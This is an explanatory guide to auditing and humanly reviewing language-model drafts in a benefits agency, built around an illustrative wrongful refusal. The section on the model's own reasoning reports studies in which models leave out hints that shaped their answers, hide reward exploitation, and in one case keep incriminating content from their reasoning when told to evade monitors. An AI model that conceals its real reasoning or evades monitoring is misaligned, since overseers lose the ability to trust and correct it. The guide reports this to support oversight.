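The benefits agency can test the hardship service on old applications to estimate how often it goes wrong. But if the warehouse worker appeals, the agency has to show how it reached that particular refusal, perhaps months later and after the service has changed. To do this, it needs an audit trail, which is a set of stored records that lets someone reconstruct how a decision was made.

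### The record for one case

| Field | What to store | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Case number and times | One number that both sides attach to every entry, and the time of each step | Agency and supplier |
| Application | The form and attachments exactly as they arrived | Agency |
| Input as sent | What the agency sent to the supplier, and the full text that the supplier's software then passed to the model | Agency holds the first, supplier the second |
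| Retrieved passages | The text of each passage, its source and its date | Supplier |
| Hidden instructions | The wording in force that day | Supplier; the model developer for any of its own |
| Model and version | The exact dated version | Supplier, if the developer discloses it |
| Settings | Length limits, filters, and the setting that controls how much drafts vary | Supplier |
| Raw output | The model's text before any filter | Supplier |
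| Draft as shown | What the officer's screen displayed | Agency |
| Officer's actions | Documents opened and edits made | Agency |
| Decision | The result, the officer's reasons, her name and her legal power to decide | Agency |

The agency needs a copy of the input its case system sent and a copy of the text that reached the model. If something is lost on the way, the agency's own copy still looks complete because the case system sent every attachment. The agency can detect the loss only by comparing the two copies.

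Some suppliers will refuse to hand over their instructions. As a compromise, the supplier can keep every dated version and give the agency a hash of each one. A hash is a short code computed from the text, and it changes if anyone alters a word. If a judge later orders the supplier to produce the instructions, the judge can use the hash to check that the supplier has produced the right version.

The agency should also test the audit trail before it needs it. Every few months, someone can pick five closed cases they had no part in and try to reconstruct each decision from the records. Gaps are much easier to deal with when they are found this way than during an appeal.

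### Reconstructing the refusal

Suppose the agency has every field for the warehouse worker. The details are illustrative.

She applied at 9.14 am on 12 May with two payslips, a bank statement and her employer's letter. The case system sent everything to the supplier a minute later. The supplier's software allowed 3,000 words for attachments. The payslips and bank statement took up 2,600, so the software passed on only the first 400 words of the letter, which described the company's difficult year. It cut the other 1,500, including the paragraph about her hours.

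The supplier's search fetched three passages from the payment rules, including the current rule on sudden loss of earnings. The model returned a summary of the applicant's wages and the word "refuse", and no filter changed it. The officer opened the draft at 2.02 pm, looked at one payslip, made no edits and signed at 2.06 pm. Her stated reason was that the applicant's wages were above the limit.

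With this record, the agency can identify where the evidence was lost. It can also rule out several other causes, since the case system sent the letter, the model had the right rule and the filters did nothing. It knows that the officer could have opened the letter but didn't. It does not yet know whether the cut caused the recommendation, because the model might have recommended refusal even if it had received the whole letter.

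### When a field is missing

Now suppose the log leaves out the model version and the settings. The agency reruns the application in August, and the new draft mentions the letter and recommends payment. The agency can't tell whether the developer released a better model, the supplier raised the word limit, or the May draft was an unlucky run. Even a model's explanations for its answers can change between runs, according to *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026). A rerun therefore can't replace the stored draft. Without the version, the agency also can't identify the other applicants whose drafts came from the same model.

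If a log omits the retrieved passages, a reviewer may be unable to tell which version of a rule the model used. For example, if the payment rules changed on 1 May, the draft of 12 May may have applied the old income limit, and the draft might not show this. A link to the rule is less reliable than a saved copy of the text, because the supplier may overwrite the page at each revision. Someone who follows the link in August would then find the current rule and may wrongly conclude that the model had it in May.

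### Keeping the record and releasing it

The records take little storage. At 2 megabytes per application, 10,000 applications a month come to about 240 gigabytes a year, which fits on a laptop. Protecting privacy is harder, because the records contain bank statements, medical details and the names of people who did not apply.

The agency should keep the full record until the appeal deadline has passed and any appeal has ended, or longer if public-records law requires it. After that, it can delete the applicant's documents from the trail and keep the version, settings, times and result, which it still needs for statistics. It should copy the supplier's fields on the day of the decision, even if the contract lets it ask for them later, because a supplier may delete its logs after a few weeks. The trail can point to attachments in the case file instead of duplicating them, if nobody can alter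 the file. The system should limit access to the trail to a few people, prevent anyone from editing it, and record who opens it.

If the warehouse worker asks for her own record, she should normally get the draft, the input and the passages. The agency must first check these for information about other people, such as colleagues whose hours the employer also cut. A journalist's request for the hidden instructions raises no privacy issue, but the supplier may claim that they are a trade secret. The agency can save time by having the supplier mark the parts it considers secret, with reasons, when it delivers the instructions.

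Any reasoning the model wrote out needs particular care because it can contain guesses about the applicant, such as "may have undeclared income". Where this text might expose personal information, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency suggests using an auditable record of the decision instead. That is sensible for everyday use, but agencies should keep the original under tighter access controls until the appeal period ends, because deleting it may destroy evidence that the applicant is entitled to see.

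### When the service takes several steps

A service that acts through agents leaves a longer trail. Suppose the supplier rebuilds the hardship service from three agents, and this time the whole letter reaches them:

| Step | Who acted | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planning agent | Wrote a prompt for the evidence agent: list income received in the past three months | Prompt sent |
| 2 | Evidence agent | Read the attachments | Wages from the payslips |
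| 3 | Evidence agent | Asked the tax office's payroll system for current earnings | No reply |
| 4 | Drafting agent | Wrote the summary and recommendation | "Refuse" |
| 5 | Officer | Read the draft and signed | Refusal |

The draft looks the same as before, but the causes are different. The planning agent limited the task to past income, which made the letter about future hours irrelevant. The payroll system then failed to respond, and the drafting agent continued as normal. A log of only the first input and the last output would show neither fault.

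For such systems, the DTA's *Agentic AI addendum to the AI technical standard for Australian Government* sets out best practice to apply alongside the main standard. It separates what agencies "must" do from what they "should" do. Agencies must assign a person accountable for what the AI agents do, even when the agents decide on their own over many steps. Records should make it possible to trace that accountability back to the agents' actions.

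Each log entry needs to identify the agent that acted. DTA tells agencies to give every agent a unique identity with its own role and access rights, and suggests keeping audit material for each decision point. In the example, the agency could then trace the prompt in step 1 to the planning agent, and from there to the head of hardship payments, who approved what that agent may do. The officer remains responsible for the refusal she signed. But if the supplier wrote the planning agent and can change it without the agency's involvement, the head of hardship payments is accountable for something she doesn't control, and the log should record who last changed the agent.

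The guidance has weaker requirements for keeping the evidence itself. Capturing the prompts that AI agents create, along with inputs and outputs throughout the process, is a "should", not a "must". The same is true of DTA's advice to log activity across agents and tools, including calls to outside services. An agency could therefore follow every "must" and still have no copy of the prompt that caused the refusal. Agencies would do better to treat both steps as compulsory for decisions about individual people.

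Monitoring is a "must", and the DTA's list of things to watch includes the sequence of actions, the exchanges between agents and tools, and the error messages from failed calls. The missing reply in step 3 would be one of these. When another organisation runs a tool, the benefits agency can record the request it sent and the answer it got, but not what happened between them. It should also make sure that no agent can delete the log, an example the DTA uses.

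Agents may also carry memory from one case to the next. If the evidence agent had stored a note that payslips are usually conclusive, the note could affect decisions about unrelated applicants. The trail should include whatever the agent read from memory in each case. The DTA also recommends rules for what agents may store, how long they may keep it, and how to purge it.

All this creates more records that people can request. RIMPA (2026), an Australian records-management body, lists freedom of information as one of the areas that AI agents directly affect. A request for every document about one application could now include dozens of prompts that no official wrote or read.

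### Testing what would have changed the result

The record shows what happened, but the agency must run a counterfactual test to find out whether the missing pages affected the decision. It changes one part of her application, as it did with the test cases, and compares the results. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two patients whose profiles differ only in age. If a model diagnoses heart disease in one and not the other, age must have affected the answer.

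Because drafts vary, the benefits agency runs each version of the application 20 times, on the same model version and with the same settings, instructions and passages. These results are illustrative:

| Version of the application | "Refuse" in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| As the model received it in May | 18 |
| With the whole letter | 3 |
| With the whole letter except the paragraph about her hours | 19 |

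The 95 per cent Wilson interval for the refusal rate is 70 to 97 per cent in the first row and 5 to 36 per cent in the second, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The third row shows that a longer letter was not enough by itself. The agency can now say that the cut probably changed the recommendation, but not what the officer would have done with a better draft.

A test like this can miss a cause when the evidence overlaps. If the bank statement also showed that the wages had stopped, the model might still recommend payment after the letter was removed, even though the letter alone would have been enough. The agency would have to remove each document separately and then both together.

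In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) suggested explaining a decision by telling the applicant how different information would have changed the result. To do this, the agency has to run the changed application through the system. Asking the model what would have changed its answer is quicker, but *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found such answers unreliable. The models tended to name changes that would obviously alter the result, such as a completely different income, and were bad at finding the smallest change that would alter it.

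Suppliers may offer feature attribution, an alternative that looks more precise. It scores each part of the input by how much it influenced the output. This can work well for a model that predicts a single number from a fixed list of facts, but there are several problems with using it on language models that an agency can reach only through an interface.

Some methods trace how the input influenced the output through the model's internal calculations, which an outside customer can't access. *RoPE-LIME* (Picov and Goru, 2026) explains that the other methods change the input repeatedly, which is expensive, and give noisy results when each change produces new text. The paper instead uses a smaller, open model to calculate influence scores for the closed model's answer. This saves money, but the scores then depend on how the smaller model responds to the text, which may differ from how the closed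 model responds.

The best-known scoring method uses Shapley values, from game theory. It adds the documents one at a time in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the result. The warehouse worker's form and four attachments give 2⁵, or 32, combinations to run. Scoring each of 40 paragraphs would require about a trillion combinations, so in practice the software runs only a sample. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) adds that the method's mathematical guarantees assume that the same input always gives the same output, which isn't true of these models.

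It is also unclear what to score. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the output could be the next word, the whole text or whether the answer is right, and that the input could be divided into words, sentences or documents. Different choices can give different scores. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) found no well-founded theory of Shapley values for open-ended text. For an appeal, the agency could remove one document and count the recommendations, which is a cruder method but one it can explain.

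### What the model writes about its own reasoning

Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer. The DTA suggests keeping this text and calls for "transparent, auditable reasoning logs" that support human review. An agency would be right to file this text as the reason for the recommendation only if the text is faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually produced the answer.

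The agency first needs to know what kind of text it has. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the model's internal computation, the raw reasoning text, a summary of that text and the explanation shown to users. Each step away from the computation can lose or distort information. A supplier's summary may leave out hesitations or corrections in the raw text, making the reasoning look more orderly than it was.

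In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested whether a model's written reasoning mentions what influenced its answer. Its researchers gave models multiple-choice questions and added hints pointing to an answer. When a hint changed the answer, they checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. The six kinds of hint included an expert's opinion, an answer the model had supposedly given earlier, and an answer key obtained without permission. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, 39 per cent. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

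Those percentages depend heavily on the test. Young used more explicit hints on 12 models with openly available weights and found admission rates from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent, with DeepSeek-R1 at 74.8. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, had reported 59 per cent for the same model, against 7 per cent for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. The results also depend on how the answers are marked, since one of Young's automatic classifiers found an admission in 69.7 per cent of 10,276 answers and the other found one in 82.6 per cent of the same answers. No single figure is good enough to quote as a model's faithfulness, but in every one of these tests the text left out a substantial share of influences.

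Disclosure also depended on the kind of hint. When models followed a hint, their reasoning mentioned it 79.4 per cent of the time if it was an unauthorised answer key, but only 35.5 per cent of the time if it was their own supposed earlier answer. A benefits file can contain a similar hint, such as a note that the service recommended refusal last year. If these results carry over from exam questions, which nobody has shown, the model could follow the old recommendation and usually not mention it. The agency can test this by adding such a note to old applications and reading the reasoning wherever the recommendation changes.

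An explanation written for the officer is likely to reveal less than the raw reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) compared the two in 10,506 answers that followed a misleading hint. In 55.4 per cent, the reasoning contained words linked to the hint but the visible answer did not. In 11.8 per cent, neither did. The study searched for keywords, including ordinary ones such as "source" and "consistent", so some matches in long reasoning texts may be accidental. The gap is still large enough that an agency shouldn't assume the on-screen explanation contains everything in the log.

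There is evidence on the other side. Mayne and colleagues asked whether explanations help someone predict what a model will do next. They took 18 models and 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients or two employees, and had other models predict the answer to the second case with and without the explanation of the first. They measured the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

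gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70 to 78 per cent, for example, the gain is 0.08 / 0.30, or about 27 per cent. The 18 models scored between 11 and 37 per cent, and their own explanations helped more than those written by other models. This is good evidence that the explanations contain real information. But 5 to 15 per cent of them were so misleading that every predicting model got the second case wrong. The cases were also short profiles with yes-or-no answers, much simpler than a hardship file.

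Reading a model's reasoning is not a dependable check either. Li and colleagues gave three AI judges a model's analysis of computer code, its reasoning and the correct answer. Across three models, the judges marked only 4 of 34 wrong analyses as incorrect. In one case, all three judges accepted a confident explanation of a security flaw, but two human reviewers rejected the explanation. An agency that uses a second model to read the hardship service's reasoning should test that model too.

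The problem may be worse with the newest models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is better than its predecessor at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and less likely to include incriminating information there. This finding comes largely from tests where OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, so it doesn't show that Astra would hide anything when summarising a payslip. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) quotes a more relevant finding from OpenAI's system card, that Astra can do many more tasks without writing out any reasoning. If a model doesn't need the text to reach its answer, there is less reason to expect the text to explain the answer.

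Google DeepMind also describes its newest model as harder to monitor than earlier ones, although it says the reasoning is still legible and informative. According to Davies and Bearman, Anthropic's internal scores for unfaithful reasoning have improved in its more powerful models, but the problem persists. They found that no leading developer reports a full set of faithfulness tests, which would need to cover justifications written to fit an answer already reached, text that accompanies the computation without describing it, and meaning hidden in the choice of words. A benefits agency therefore can't look up whether the model behind its service reports its reasoning faithfully.

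### What to put in a statement of reasons

The officer's reasons have to come from the evidence and the payment rules, because she made the decision. The model's written reasoning can help her decide what to check. If it mentions wages from the payslips but not the letter, she should open the letter and cite it, since she can verify it.

The text should not serve as proof of why the service recommended refusal. "The service's reasoning mentioned only the payslips" is a fact about the record. "The service recommended refusal because of the payslips" is a claim about the cause, and the agency needs a counterfactual test to support it. On appeal, the agency in the example could write:

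> A software service drafted a summary of your application but left out your employer's letter, because the software passed on only the first 400 words. The officer did not open the letter before she refused your claim. When we ran your application again with the whole letter, the service recommended payment in 17 of 20 attempts.

Each sentence is based on a log entry or a test that the applicant can ask to see. If she also asks for the model's written reasoning, the agency can attach it, labelling it as text the service generated and stating whether it is the raw version or a summary.

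## Human review of individual outputs

When the officer refused the warehouse worker's claim, nothing on the screen suggested that the summary had left out the employer's letter. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes two forms of it. People make omission errors when they fail to act because the system raised no alert, and commission errors when they follow its advice despite evidence against it. The officer made both errors when she didn't look for evidence missing from the summary and signed a refusal that the letter contradicted.

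An officer's signature may satisfy a legal requirement for human oversight, but whether it protects applicants depends on how often officers catch faulty drafts, which an agency can measure.

### What a reviewer needs

A rule can require a "human in the loop", a person who checks or approves an output before it takes effect, without giving that person a real chance to change it. The FedScoop opinion piece *Just having a ‘human in the loop’ is not AI governance* warns that the reviewer may lack the information, expertise, time or institutional support to challenge the system.

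The hardship officer needs the whole application next to the draft, because she can't tell from a summary what it leaves out. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), a study with a large Canadian child welfare agency, found that language models could help caseworkers trace themes through a family's case. But the models could not correctly identify which case notes were relevant to the family's goals, especially in complex cases. Linking each sentence of a summary to its source would help the officer check what the draft contains, but would not lead her to the letter it omits. Her screen should also list every attachment with its length and mark the ones she hasn't opened.

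Time limits can discourage officers from checking AI summaries against the original documents. A 1,900-word letter from an employer, for example, takes about eight minutes to read. If the agency expects six minutes a case, an officer can meet the target by trusting the summary but not by reading the whole letter. The agency should treat the six minutes as an average and allow more time for long applications.

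The officer also has to know the payment rules well enough to decide the case without the draft. Green notes that automating part of a job can erode people's skills, so each officer should regularly decide some applications from scratch.

Finally, the officer must be able to change the result without facing extra work or a penalty. Some agencies that use risk scores require written reasons and a supervisor's approval for every override (a decision that departs from the output). Green lists this among the practices that researchers should evaluate. Its drawback for hardship claims is that an officer can accept a wrong refusal with one click, but correcting it takes a written justification and a supervisor's approval. The agency should ask officers for a short reason based on the evidence, whether they agree or disagree with the output. It also shouldn't mark officers down for disagreeing often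 until someone has checked whether they were right.

### How many errors remain after review

Reviewers can correct wrong drafts, but they can also spoil right ones. A simple formula combines the two:

final error rate = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

Here e is the share of drafts that are wrong, d is the share of wrong drafts that reviewers catch and correct, and f is the share of right drafts that reviewers make wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that the agency had put the service into use at the 6 per cent error rate from its first test, and that reviewers introduce errors into 1 per cent of the right drafts. If they catch and correct half of the wrong ones, the final error rate is 0.06 × 0.5 + 0.94 × 0.01, or 3.9 per cent. The table also shows the 3 per cent error rate the service reached after repairs.

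| Wrong drafts (e) | Reviewers catch (d) | Wrong results in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 50% | 394 |
| 6% | 80% | 214 |
| 3% | 50% | 247 |
| 3% | 80% | 157 |

In every row with a 6 per cent error rate, reviewers introduced 94 of the wrong results themselves. Their mistakes matter little when there are 600 faulty drafts to catch, but matter more as the service improves. If a later version erred in 1 per cent of cases, the same reviewers would have to catch 99 per cent of its errors to avoid increasing the total number of wrong results.

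The agency can also compare these figures with the 5.0 per cent error rate of its officers' own summaries. At the 6 per cent rate, reviewers must catch about a third of the faulty drafts for the reviewed summaries to have a lower error rate than the officers' own.

The formula gives a wrongly refused payment the same weight as a wrongly granted one, so the agency should calculate the two separately. It also assumes that a reviewer who spots an error corrects it properly.

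At six minutes a case, reviewing 10,000 drafts takes 1,000 hours a month, which is full-time work for about seven officers.

### Ways to organise the review

The agency could use those hours differently. The table is based on the assumptions that the service recommends refusal in 70 per cent of cases and that an officer needs 20 minutes to decide an application without a draft.

| Design | Hours a month | Main weakness |
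|---|---|---|
| Review every draft for six minutes | 1,000 | Attention fades when nearly every draft is right |
| Review by risk: only the 7,000 recommended refusals | 700 | Errors in the other 3,000 go through |
| Decide first, then spend two minutes comparing with the draft | About 3,700 | Takes longer than working without the service |
| Two reviewers, with a third for disagreements | About 2,200 | Both may miss the same thing |

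Reviewing every output gives each applicant the same protection in theory. But an officer who handles 70 drafts a day at a 3 per cent error rate must find about two faulty ones without knowing in advance which they are.

**Reviewing by risk** directs officers to the cases where a mistake would do the most harm, so its results depend on how well the agency ranks cases. If 80 per cent of errors fall among the cases officers review, and officers catch 60 per cent of those, they catch 48 per cent of all errors. The agency should base the ranking on facts it holds itself, such as the length of the attachments. The service's confidence score could have marked the warehouse worker's case as simple, because the model processed clear payslips and almost none of the letter.

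**Deciding first** means the officer records a provisional result before the draft appears, so the draft can't shape her first reading. Green cites experiments in which this improved joint decisions by people and algorithms. The test of the Department for Transport's consultation tool also supports this approach, because people who started from the machine's answers ended up much closer to them. The method suits a sample of cases or the most serious refusals, because it uses more time than the service saves. Officers in a hurry may also enter a token answer to unlock the draft.

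Agencies can also show reviewers advice only when it seems likely to help. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022), people who received an algorithm's advice only in selected cases made more accurate predictions than people who received it every time. Participants also showed signs of imitating the algorithm after repeated exposure. An officer who has read the service's drafts for a year may therefore imitate them even when she makes her first decision without seeing one.

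A second reviewer helps much more if someone settles the disagreements between the two. Suppose the service gets 6 per cent of 10,000 drafts wrong, and each reviewer, working independently, catches 60 per cent of the errors but spoils 1 per cent of the correct drafts. One reviewer leaves 334 wrong results. If either of two reviewers can change a draft, 283 remain, because the second catches more errors but also spoils more correct drafts. If a third official decides the roughly 470 cases on which they disagree, and always decides correctly, only 97 remain.

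Real reviewers will do worse than this because they aren't independent. Two officers who read the same half-page summary will probably both miss the letter. The second officer should work without the first one's notes and preferably without the draft.

For the hardship service, the agency could reasonably review every recommended refusal and every application with long attachments. It could also have officers decide a small random share of cases before they see the AI's recommendation.

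### Why a low override rate proves little

Agencies often know how many drafts their officers changed, but a low number does not show that the service works. Suppose two offices each process 10,000 drafts a month and change 200. In the first, the service made 200 errors and officers corrected them all. In the second, the service made 1,000 errors, and officers corrected 100 of them but introduced errors into 100 correct drafts, so 1,000 results are still wrong.

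Frequent disagreement with an AI system does not prove that human review works. Green reports that some official guidance treats decisions as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. An agency could meet this standard by urging officers to disagree more, but if 3 per cent of drafts are wrong, most of the extra changes would introduce errors into correct drafts.

### Measuring the catch rate with seeded errors

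An agency can measure the share of wrong outputs that reviewers catch by planting seeded errors, which are outputs known to be wrong, among the real ones. Airports test screeners in a similar way by inserting fake images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags.

The benefits agency takes 50 closed applications with agreed answers, puts one material error into each draft, and spreads them over a month. Officers spend about five hours reviewing them. If they catch 30 of the errors, the catch rate is 60 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 46 to 72 per cent. At a 6 per cent error rate, a catch rate in that range would leave roughly 260 to 420 wrong results a month. With 200 seeded errors and the same catch rate, the interval would be 53 to 67 per cent.

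The planted errors have to resemble the service's real ones. Suppose 25 of the 50 drafts gave a wrong amount, and officers caught 22 of them. The other 25 left out important evidence, and officers caught only 8, which makes the overall catch rate 60 per cent. If 80 per cent of the service's real errors are omissions and the rest are wrong amounts, officers would catch only about 43 per cent of real errors at these rates.

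Deliberately flawed drafts also have to be rare, because officers who found a fault in every second draft would soon check more carefully than usual. Planting 50 among 10,000 drafts is a rate of one in 200. *Think Before You Accept* (2026), a randomised experiment on how students handle a language model's writing suggestions, used four sound suggestions and four deliberately flawed ones, a ratio that suits only a short experiment. A configuration error stopped some students from selecting more than one suggestion, so the researchers could not analyse which suggestions one of the three groups had chosen. An agency should try its own set-up on a few officers first to catch such errors.

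Agencies can use seeded errors, such as a deliberately wrong wage, only where the right answer is clear. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that it is hard to establish whether automation bias influenced a decision when people dispute what the unbiased outcome would have been. An agency can't fairly treat a judgement as a seeded error if two experienced officials would decide the case differently.

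The agency can estimate f by having a second official check the drafts that officers changed, since an officer can make a correct draft wrong only by changing it. To find the real errors that officers missed, the agency must check a separate sample of signed decisions.

A planted refusal must never reach a real applicant. The agency can prevent this with a few precautions:

- **Use closed cases.** The planted applications should carry changed names and dummy contact details, in case an officer rings the employer. Nobody should be waiting for the result.
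- **Block the exits.** The case system should be unable to send a letter or make a payment under these case numbers.
- **Count them back in.** Someone outside the team keeps the list and checks each evening that every signed test case has closed.
- **Tell the officer afterwards.** She should learn that it was a test as soon as she signs, and see what she missed.
- **Keep them out of the records.** Test cases should not appear in payment statistics or count towards an officer's targets.

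Officers should know in advance that the agency tests them with seeded errors, and managers should not use the results to discipline individuals. Otherwise officers will put their effort into spotting the test cases. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases, which these tests can supply.

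### What experiments have found

The results of experiments on human review seem to conflict. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants. The third group were civil servants. Participants saw a prediction of teachers' performance that contradicted other evidence they were given. Some were told the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert.

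Participants did not follow the algorithm's advice more than the expert's, so the researchers found no automation bias. In the second experiment, participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert. The civil servants did not do this. They took part soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare-benefit fraud, and the researchers suggest that the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination.

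This is good evidence that officials don't automatically trust a machine more than a person, but weaker evidence that they check enough, because an official who accepts everything from both sources would also treat them the same.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger test of whether human oversight prevents discrimination. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between applicants for jobs or loans. Each saw 12 pairs. One group had no AI, one had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and one had a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had, and warned that relying on the generic one could lead them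 to discriminate.

Participants followed the fair AI no more often than the generic one. Even when either AI rated one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, barely above chance. The researchers call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice. Most participants would have earned more by following the AI every time.

Even this weak influence changed whom professionals chose. Without AI, they favoured women. With the fair AI they showed no such preference, and with the generic AI they discriminated against women. The generic AI also made them less likely to choose Italians. A benefits agency with similar results would see its officers often overriding the service and might wrongly conclude that they were protecting applicants from its bias.

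In follow-up interviews with 13 volunteers, participants put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override. The experiment measured job performance by how many sums an applicant could add in five minutes, so its exact percentages are a poor guide to real hiring.

A University of Washington experiment with simulated language-model advice found much stronger influence. According to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, participants chose three of five candidates to interview, four of whom were equally qualified, first without AI and then with neutral, moderately biased or severely biased recommendations. Participants followed severely biased recommendations up to 90 per cent of the time, according to TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*. They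 were people recruited online rather than professional recruiters. Bias fell by 13 per cent when participants first took a test designed to reveal unconscious associations.

The designs explain much of the difference. In the Washington experiment, the candidates were equally qualified, so participants had no evidence against the AI's choice and lost nothing by accepting it. In the Dutch experiments, participants could easily see the contrary evidence. The Joint Research Centre's participants had an explicit warning, a list of their own preferences and every relevant fact on one screen.

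The hardship officer's position is worse than any of these, because she has to go looking for the evidence against the draft. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a study closer to her situation, in which 77 people used a language model to which researchers had added plausible false information. Those who relied on it most tended to copy whole paragraphs without reading the task properly, and they sometimes accepted false information even after hesitating. An agency can look for similar signs in its logs, such as refusals that officers signed without opening an attachment.

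Good outputs do help reviewers. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which chatbots helped benefits caseworkers answer factual questions when the chatbots were accurate. None of these experiments measures what share of errors the agency's own reviewers catch, so the agency still needs to test them with seeded errors.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green, then at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasised human discretion, and 7 called for "meaningful" human input. He argues that all of them assume people can reliably oversee algorithms, and that most research contradicts this. Police in London, for example, judged facial-recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges have often overridden recommendations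 to release defendants, and have treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it, and explanations can make people trust wrong advice more.

He concludes that oversight rules can do harm by making flawed systems look safe. They also shift blame onto the people who use the systems. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial-recognition match, the companies behind the system blamed the officers. The police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, blamed "sloppy" investigative work. In the hardship example, the agency could similarly blame the officer for not opening the letter, although the supplier set the word limit and her managers set the pace of work.

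Green would require agencies to justify a system in writing before they adopt it, with experimental evidence that the proposed oversight works, and then to win public approval. He says officials should improve an algorithm or stop using it if they don't trust it without frequent overrides.

The evidence is arguably more mixed than Green's conclusion suggests. He cites a study of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. Much of his evidence also concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, which nobody can check when the decision is made. A hardship officer can check a summary against the letter in a few minutes, so her task is more manageable than a judge's, provided she has the time and uses it.

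Others defend oversight by improving its design or broadening its purpose. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) offers a framework that starts by defining the task, its risks and the system's role, which would give reviewers a clearer idea of what to look for. *Better together*, an article on the EU's AI Act, links oversight to accountability and empathy as well as non-discrimination. An applicant who is refused a payment may well value having a person who must answer for the decision, even if that person catches few errors. But this doesn't excuse a low catch rate, because the applicant needs the payment more.

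The public approval Green proposes may stop an agency from adopting a bad system, but it won't reveal one missing letter five months later. He doesn't propose simply removing human review, and his demand for evidence is compatible with keeping it. An agency could largely meet that demand by testing officers with and without drafts before adoption, then regularly inserting errors to see whether officers catch them.

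### When there are too few reviewers

On 21 October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because cuts had left the department without the staff and contract support to do it. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that he wants AI agents to do the work and report back. He would give them minimal privileges and let them run without a person only where an agency has analysed its networks and has a strong risk-management framework and a well-protected network zone.

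At the same event, Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, argued instead for keeping humans in the loop. He compared using AI to giving a child a gun, where the adult remains responsible for the consequences. Other speakers mostly stressed governance. The National Nuclear Security Administration, for instance, uses only specific models and monitors them continuously. FedScoop reports that the Department of Transportation is also considering whether workers always need to be in the loop, and that one of the department's technology leaders worries that workers could become a "limiting factor".

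Unlike Rojas, USDA says publicly that human judgement and oversight remain essential to all its AI activities. The department also has a poor record on risk management, which Rojas says must be strong if human review is to be given up. In May, the USDA Office of Inspector General published *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026). The inspectors found that the department had not met several White House requirements, including the minimum practices for high-impact AI due in April, according to FedManager's *USDA AI Oversight Lags as Watchdog Warns of Cybersecurity Gaps*. The department acknowledges in its compliance plan that limited funding raises the risk of improper deployments. A staff shortage therefore weakens both the safeguards Rojas wants to rely on and the human review he would give up.

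People can't check everything. FedTech's *The AI Use That's Producing Results for Federal Agencies* (2026) reports that the US agency running Medicare and Medicaid processes 4 to 5 million claims a day and has about 500 fraud investigators. Divided evenly, that would leave each investigator about three seconds per claim. The agency instead uses risk-based review, with some 250 models picking out suspicious billing for people to examine.

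But Rojas spoke as a security specialist, and his safeguards suit running networks. Minimal privileges limit the damage an agent can do, and network monitoring can show that it has accessed something it shouldn't, but neither would reveal that a summary had left out an employer's letter.

A benefits agency short of staff should first work out how many hours it has for review. Suppose it can spare 500 a month, but reviewing every recommended refusal takes 700, even if the law lets it pay recommended grants without individual review. Its managers can then ask for the missing 200 hours, which is between one and two more officers. Without them, 2,000 applicants a month will either wait longer or receive a refusal that nobody has properly checked, and the head of hardship payments should have to record in writing which of the two they chose.

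## Sampling outputs to measure error over time

An officer who reviews 70 drafts a day will see about four faulty ones at a 6 per cent error rate and about six at 9 per cent. Even if she caught them all, she would hardly notice the difference, yet it means 300 more faulty drafts a month across the agency. To detect such a change, the agency has to continually measure the results of the whole service.

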